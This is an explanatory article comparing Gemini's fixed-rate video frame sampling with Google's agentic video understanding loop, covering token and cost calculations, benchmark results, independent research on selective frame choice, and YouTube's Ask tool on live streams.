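Before Gemini can answer a question about a video, software must convert the pictures and sound into tokens, the small units of data that a language model processes. A token of text is about four characters, and 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. Each video frame becomes a set number of tokens that depends on the resolution.

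Gemini's standard method, which Google calls static processing, takes one frame per second by default. It puts all the frames into the model's input at once, along with the sound and a timestamp for every second. Developers can change the rate, but the same rate applies to the whole clip they submit.

Sampling frames at a fixed rate works poorly for some parts of a video. If a lecturer leaves one slide up for ten minutes, the model receives 600 nearly identical pictures. If a magician switches two cards in half a second, the switch may fall between two frames. Raising the rate would catch the switch but would also produce thousands more pictures of everything else.

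Google has previously limited the processing required by using fewer frames. *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* (Baddepudi, Yang and Lučić, 2025) reports that Google used at most 256 frames per video on most benchmarks when it tested Gemini 2.5. For a 90-minute lecture, that would be one frame every 21 seconds. The exception was 1H-VideoQA, a long-video test for which Google allowed 7,200 frames, enough for two hours at one frame per second.

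### How the agentic method answers a question

On 1 September 2026, Google gave developers an alternative called agentic video understanding. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the model requests a section of the transcript, sound or frames, examines it, and then either requests more or writes an answer. The model doesn't receive the whole video at the start, and it can change the frame rate and resolution between requests.

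In its developer guide, Google gives an example in which a user asks for the three main arguments in a lecture. The process runs as follows:

1. The model requests the transcript to find the main topics.
2. Software loads the transcript and adds it to the model's input.
3. The model requests frames to check what the slides show.
4. Software loads those frames.
5. The model combines the evidence and writes the answer.

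Suppose the lecturer introduces the arguments 12, 41 and 70 minutes into a 90-minute talk. The model could find all three in the transcript and load 20 seconds of video around each. At one frame per second, that would be 60 frames instead of 5,400 for the whole talk. If the writing on a slide was too small to read, the model could request that section again at a higher resolution.

A question about something nobody mentions, such as the colour of the lecturer's pen, is harder to answer. The transcript wouldn't help, so the model would have to scan the frames, perhaps starting with a few widely spaced ones.

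Selecting sections also creates a new kind of error. If the lecturer makes the third argument without announcing it, the model may never load that part of the talk and may choose a lesser point instead. The standard method gives the model the whole lecture, though the model can still miss something in it.

### The cost of a 90-minute lecture

The standard method takes one frame per second, or 5,400 frames for a 90-minute lecture. Google's developer guide lists 66 tokens per frame at the default low resolution, so the frames take 356,400 tokens. Sound adds 32 tokens per second, and timestamps and other data add a few more. Google rounds the total to about 100 tokens per second of video, or 540,000 for the lecture.

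| Resolution | Frames alone | Frames, sound and other data | After an 88% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (default) | 5,400 × 66 = 356,400 | 5,400 × 100 = 540,000 | 64,800 |
| High | 5,400 × 258 = 1,393,200 | 5,400 × 300 = 1,620,000 | 194,400 |

The last column uses the largest saving Google reports for the agentic method. At high resolution, a model with a limit of one million tokens can take only about an hour of video, so the standard method couldn't process this lecture in one request.

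Google's *Media resolution* lists slightly different rates: 70 tokens per frame at low resolution and 25 tokens per second of sound. At those rates, the lecture would use 513,000 tokens before timestamps. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

In Google's example, a one-hour lecture goes from about 1.08 million tokens to about 108,000. The first number matches the high-resolution rate, so a developer using the default setting would start from about 360,000 tokens. The 90% saving in the example is slightly more than Google's stated maximum, so the figures are probably rounded for illustration.

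### Google's test results

Google says the agentic method cuts token use by up to 88% and costs by up to 66%, and improves accuracy by up to 7%. These are the best results Google reports, so the gains for an average video or question would usually be smaller.

PPC Land (2026) took the individual results from Google's charts, which compare the two methods on Gemini 3.7 Flash using the Minerva, LVBench and 1H-VideoQA benchmarks. According to *Active Video Perception* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Minerva has 1,515 questions about videos averaging 12 minutes, and LVBench has 1,549 questions about hour-long videos.

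| Benchmark | Tokens per question, standard | Tokens per question, agentic | Fall in tokens | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 80,900 | 33,600 | 58% | 73.7% | 79.0% |
| 1H-VideoQA | 397,600 | 47,700 | 88% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| LVBench | 300,300 | 36,000 | 88% | 85.1% | 88.6% |

The 88% saving in tokens comes from the two long-video tests, and the 7% improvement in accuracy comes from Minerva, where the saving was smallest. A simple average of the three tests gives 78% fewer tokens and a 4% improvement in accuracy. The accuracy gains are relative to the starting score, so the 7% gain on Minerva is a rise of 5.3 percentage points.

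The saving for a ten-minute video is probably closer to Minerva's 58% than to 88%, because the model has less to skip.

The 66% cut in costs is harder to check because none of Google's charts shows it. Using the closest one, a chart for 1H-VideoQA, PPC Land estimated that the cost per question fell from roughly $0.25 to $0.10, or 60%. PPC Land suggests that costs fall less than token use because the loop makes the model write more reasoning, and Google charges more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

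At the July prices for Gemini 3.6 Flash, $1.50 per million tokens read and $7.50 per million written, reading the lecture's 540,000 tokens would cost $0.81. Suppose the agentic method used 64,800 tokens, including 30,000 for reasoning (an invented figure). The reasoning would cost about $0.23 and the rest about $0.05, for a total of $0.28. That is 66% less than the standard method, ignoring whatever the standard method writes, even though the agentic method used 88% fewer tokens.

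Google chose the benchmarks, ran the tests itself and published no comparison of waiting times. The one figure from outside the company came from Ponder, a firm that uses Gemini to find usable moments in raw footage. Ponder reported that Google's method used about 71% fewer input tokens than Ponder's own selective system, so the figure doesn't confirm the savings over fixed-rate sampling.

### Independent tests of the same idea

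Nine months before Google's launch, Wang and colleagues, at Salesforce and the University of North Carolina, tested a similar loop built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One part plans what to look for, where to look and how many frames to take. Another examines that section of the video and writes timestamped notes. A third assigns the evidence a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.7, the process repeats, for up to three rounds.

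In one example, the question was where on the screen a monument called Tombstone first appeared in a clip that introduced a German woman. The system scanned the whole video at one frame every two seconds and narrowed the search to the ten seconds between 1:00 and 1:10. These frames lacked detail, so it rescanned those ten seconds at two frames per second and a higher resolution. It found the monument on a hill in the upper left of the picture.

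The loop raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 67.4% to 74.8% on LVBench and from 61.8% to 65.6% on Minerva. A single round scored 72.6% on LVBench, so most of the gain there came from planning the first look well. The system took an average of 145 seconds to answer an LVBench question, much longer than most people would wait in the middle of a video. Google's version may be far quicker, since it runs on newer models.

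A more recent experiment kept the amount of input almost equal. *VideoDispatch* (Xu, Ghosh and Liu, 2026) tested GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI language model, with about 46,000 input tokens per LVBench question for each method. The VideoDispatch system scans the whole video at low resolution, then searches for frames that match particular instructions. It answered 59.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.0% when the model received 400 evenly spaced frames. The improvement therefore came from choosing better frames, not from using more input.

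The search made almost no difference on a set of long videos from another benchmark, Video-MME, where most questions were about the video as a whole, such as the order of events. GPT-6-Luna scored 64.6% after the quick look and 64.3% after the search. If Google's method gives similar results, accuracy should improve more for viewers who ask what a sign said than for those who ask for a summary.

The systems in both experiments had no sound or subtitles, so the results support choosing frames selectively but don't test the transcript search that Google's lecture example depends on. A transcript should make it easier to find the right section of a talk or interview, but would help much less with a silent repair video.

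### Whether the new method has reached YouTube

Doshi and Lučić wrote that agentic video understanding would power Ask YouTube on the watch page "in the coming months", with answers "grounded in the visuals". By early December, three months later, Google had not announced that it had made the change.

It is also unclear what the new method would replace, because on 2 September Search Engine Journal found that YouTube's help page didn't explain how the tool analyses a video. The tool could be using the standard method of one frame per second, relying mostly on the transcript, or doing something else. Developers can see in Gemini's output whether the model requested parts of a video, but YouTube doesn't describe any such record for viewers, so a good answer about something on screen doesn't show that the new method has arrived.

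Google may not want to use the loop for every video, because it can delay the start of an answer. The developer guide recommends the standard method for clips under five minutes when speed is important. Developers can choose a method for each video, so YouTube could presumably keep the standard one for short videos and use the loop for lectures.

Google's announcement covers only the watch-page tool. There is no evidence that Ask YouTube search uses the method or will get it. Examining one open video is also less work than examining every candidate for a search answer.

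### Live streams

On 30 November, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, announced that the watch-page tool was coming to "select live streams". He wrote that viewers can ask about "what's happening on screen" or explore a topic without pausing (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube expands AI chatbot to livestreams*). According to McNeal, YouTube had said in October that the tool would soon work on both Shorts and live streams, but Mohan's announcement covered only live streams.

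On a stream that has the tool, viewers tap the Gemini icon beside the Share button, then choose a suggested question or type their own. Mohan did not say in the announcement which streams were eligible.

Oberoi reported that the tool's answers cover a stream only up to the point the viewer has reached. Someone who joins a chess tournament two hours late could ask who has been knocked out so far. A viewer who has gone back to the second game should not be told who won the third.

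Because the tool uses the web, it could reveal a result that a news site has published while the viewer is still an hour behind. YouTube has not said whether the limit applies to information from outside the stream.

Until now, latecomers have had to skip back through the recording or ask in the live chat, where questions can scroll off the screen before anyone answers if the stream is busy. Oberoi thinks the tool also helps streamers, who can spend less time repeating what has happened. They could pin a chat message telling new arrivals to ask the tool.

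Streamers who send latecomers to the tool won't have checked its summary. If it names the wrong player as eliminated, latecomers can't spot the mistake from memory because they didn't see that part of the game. Some streamers may also prefer to be asked what a newcomer missed, because the question starts a conversation with them and the other viewers.
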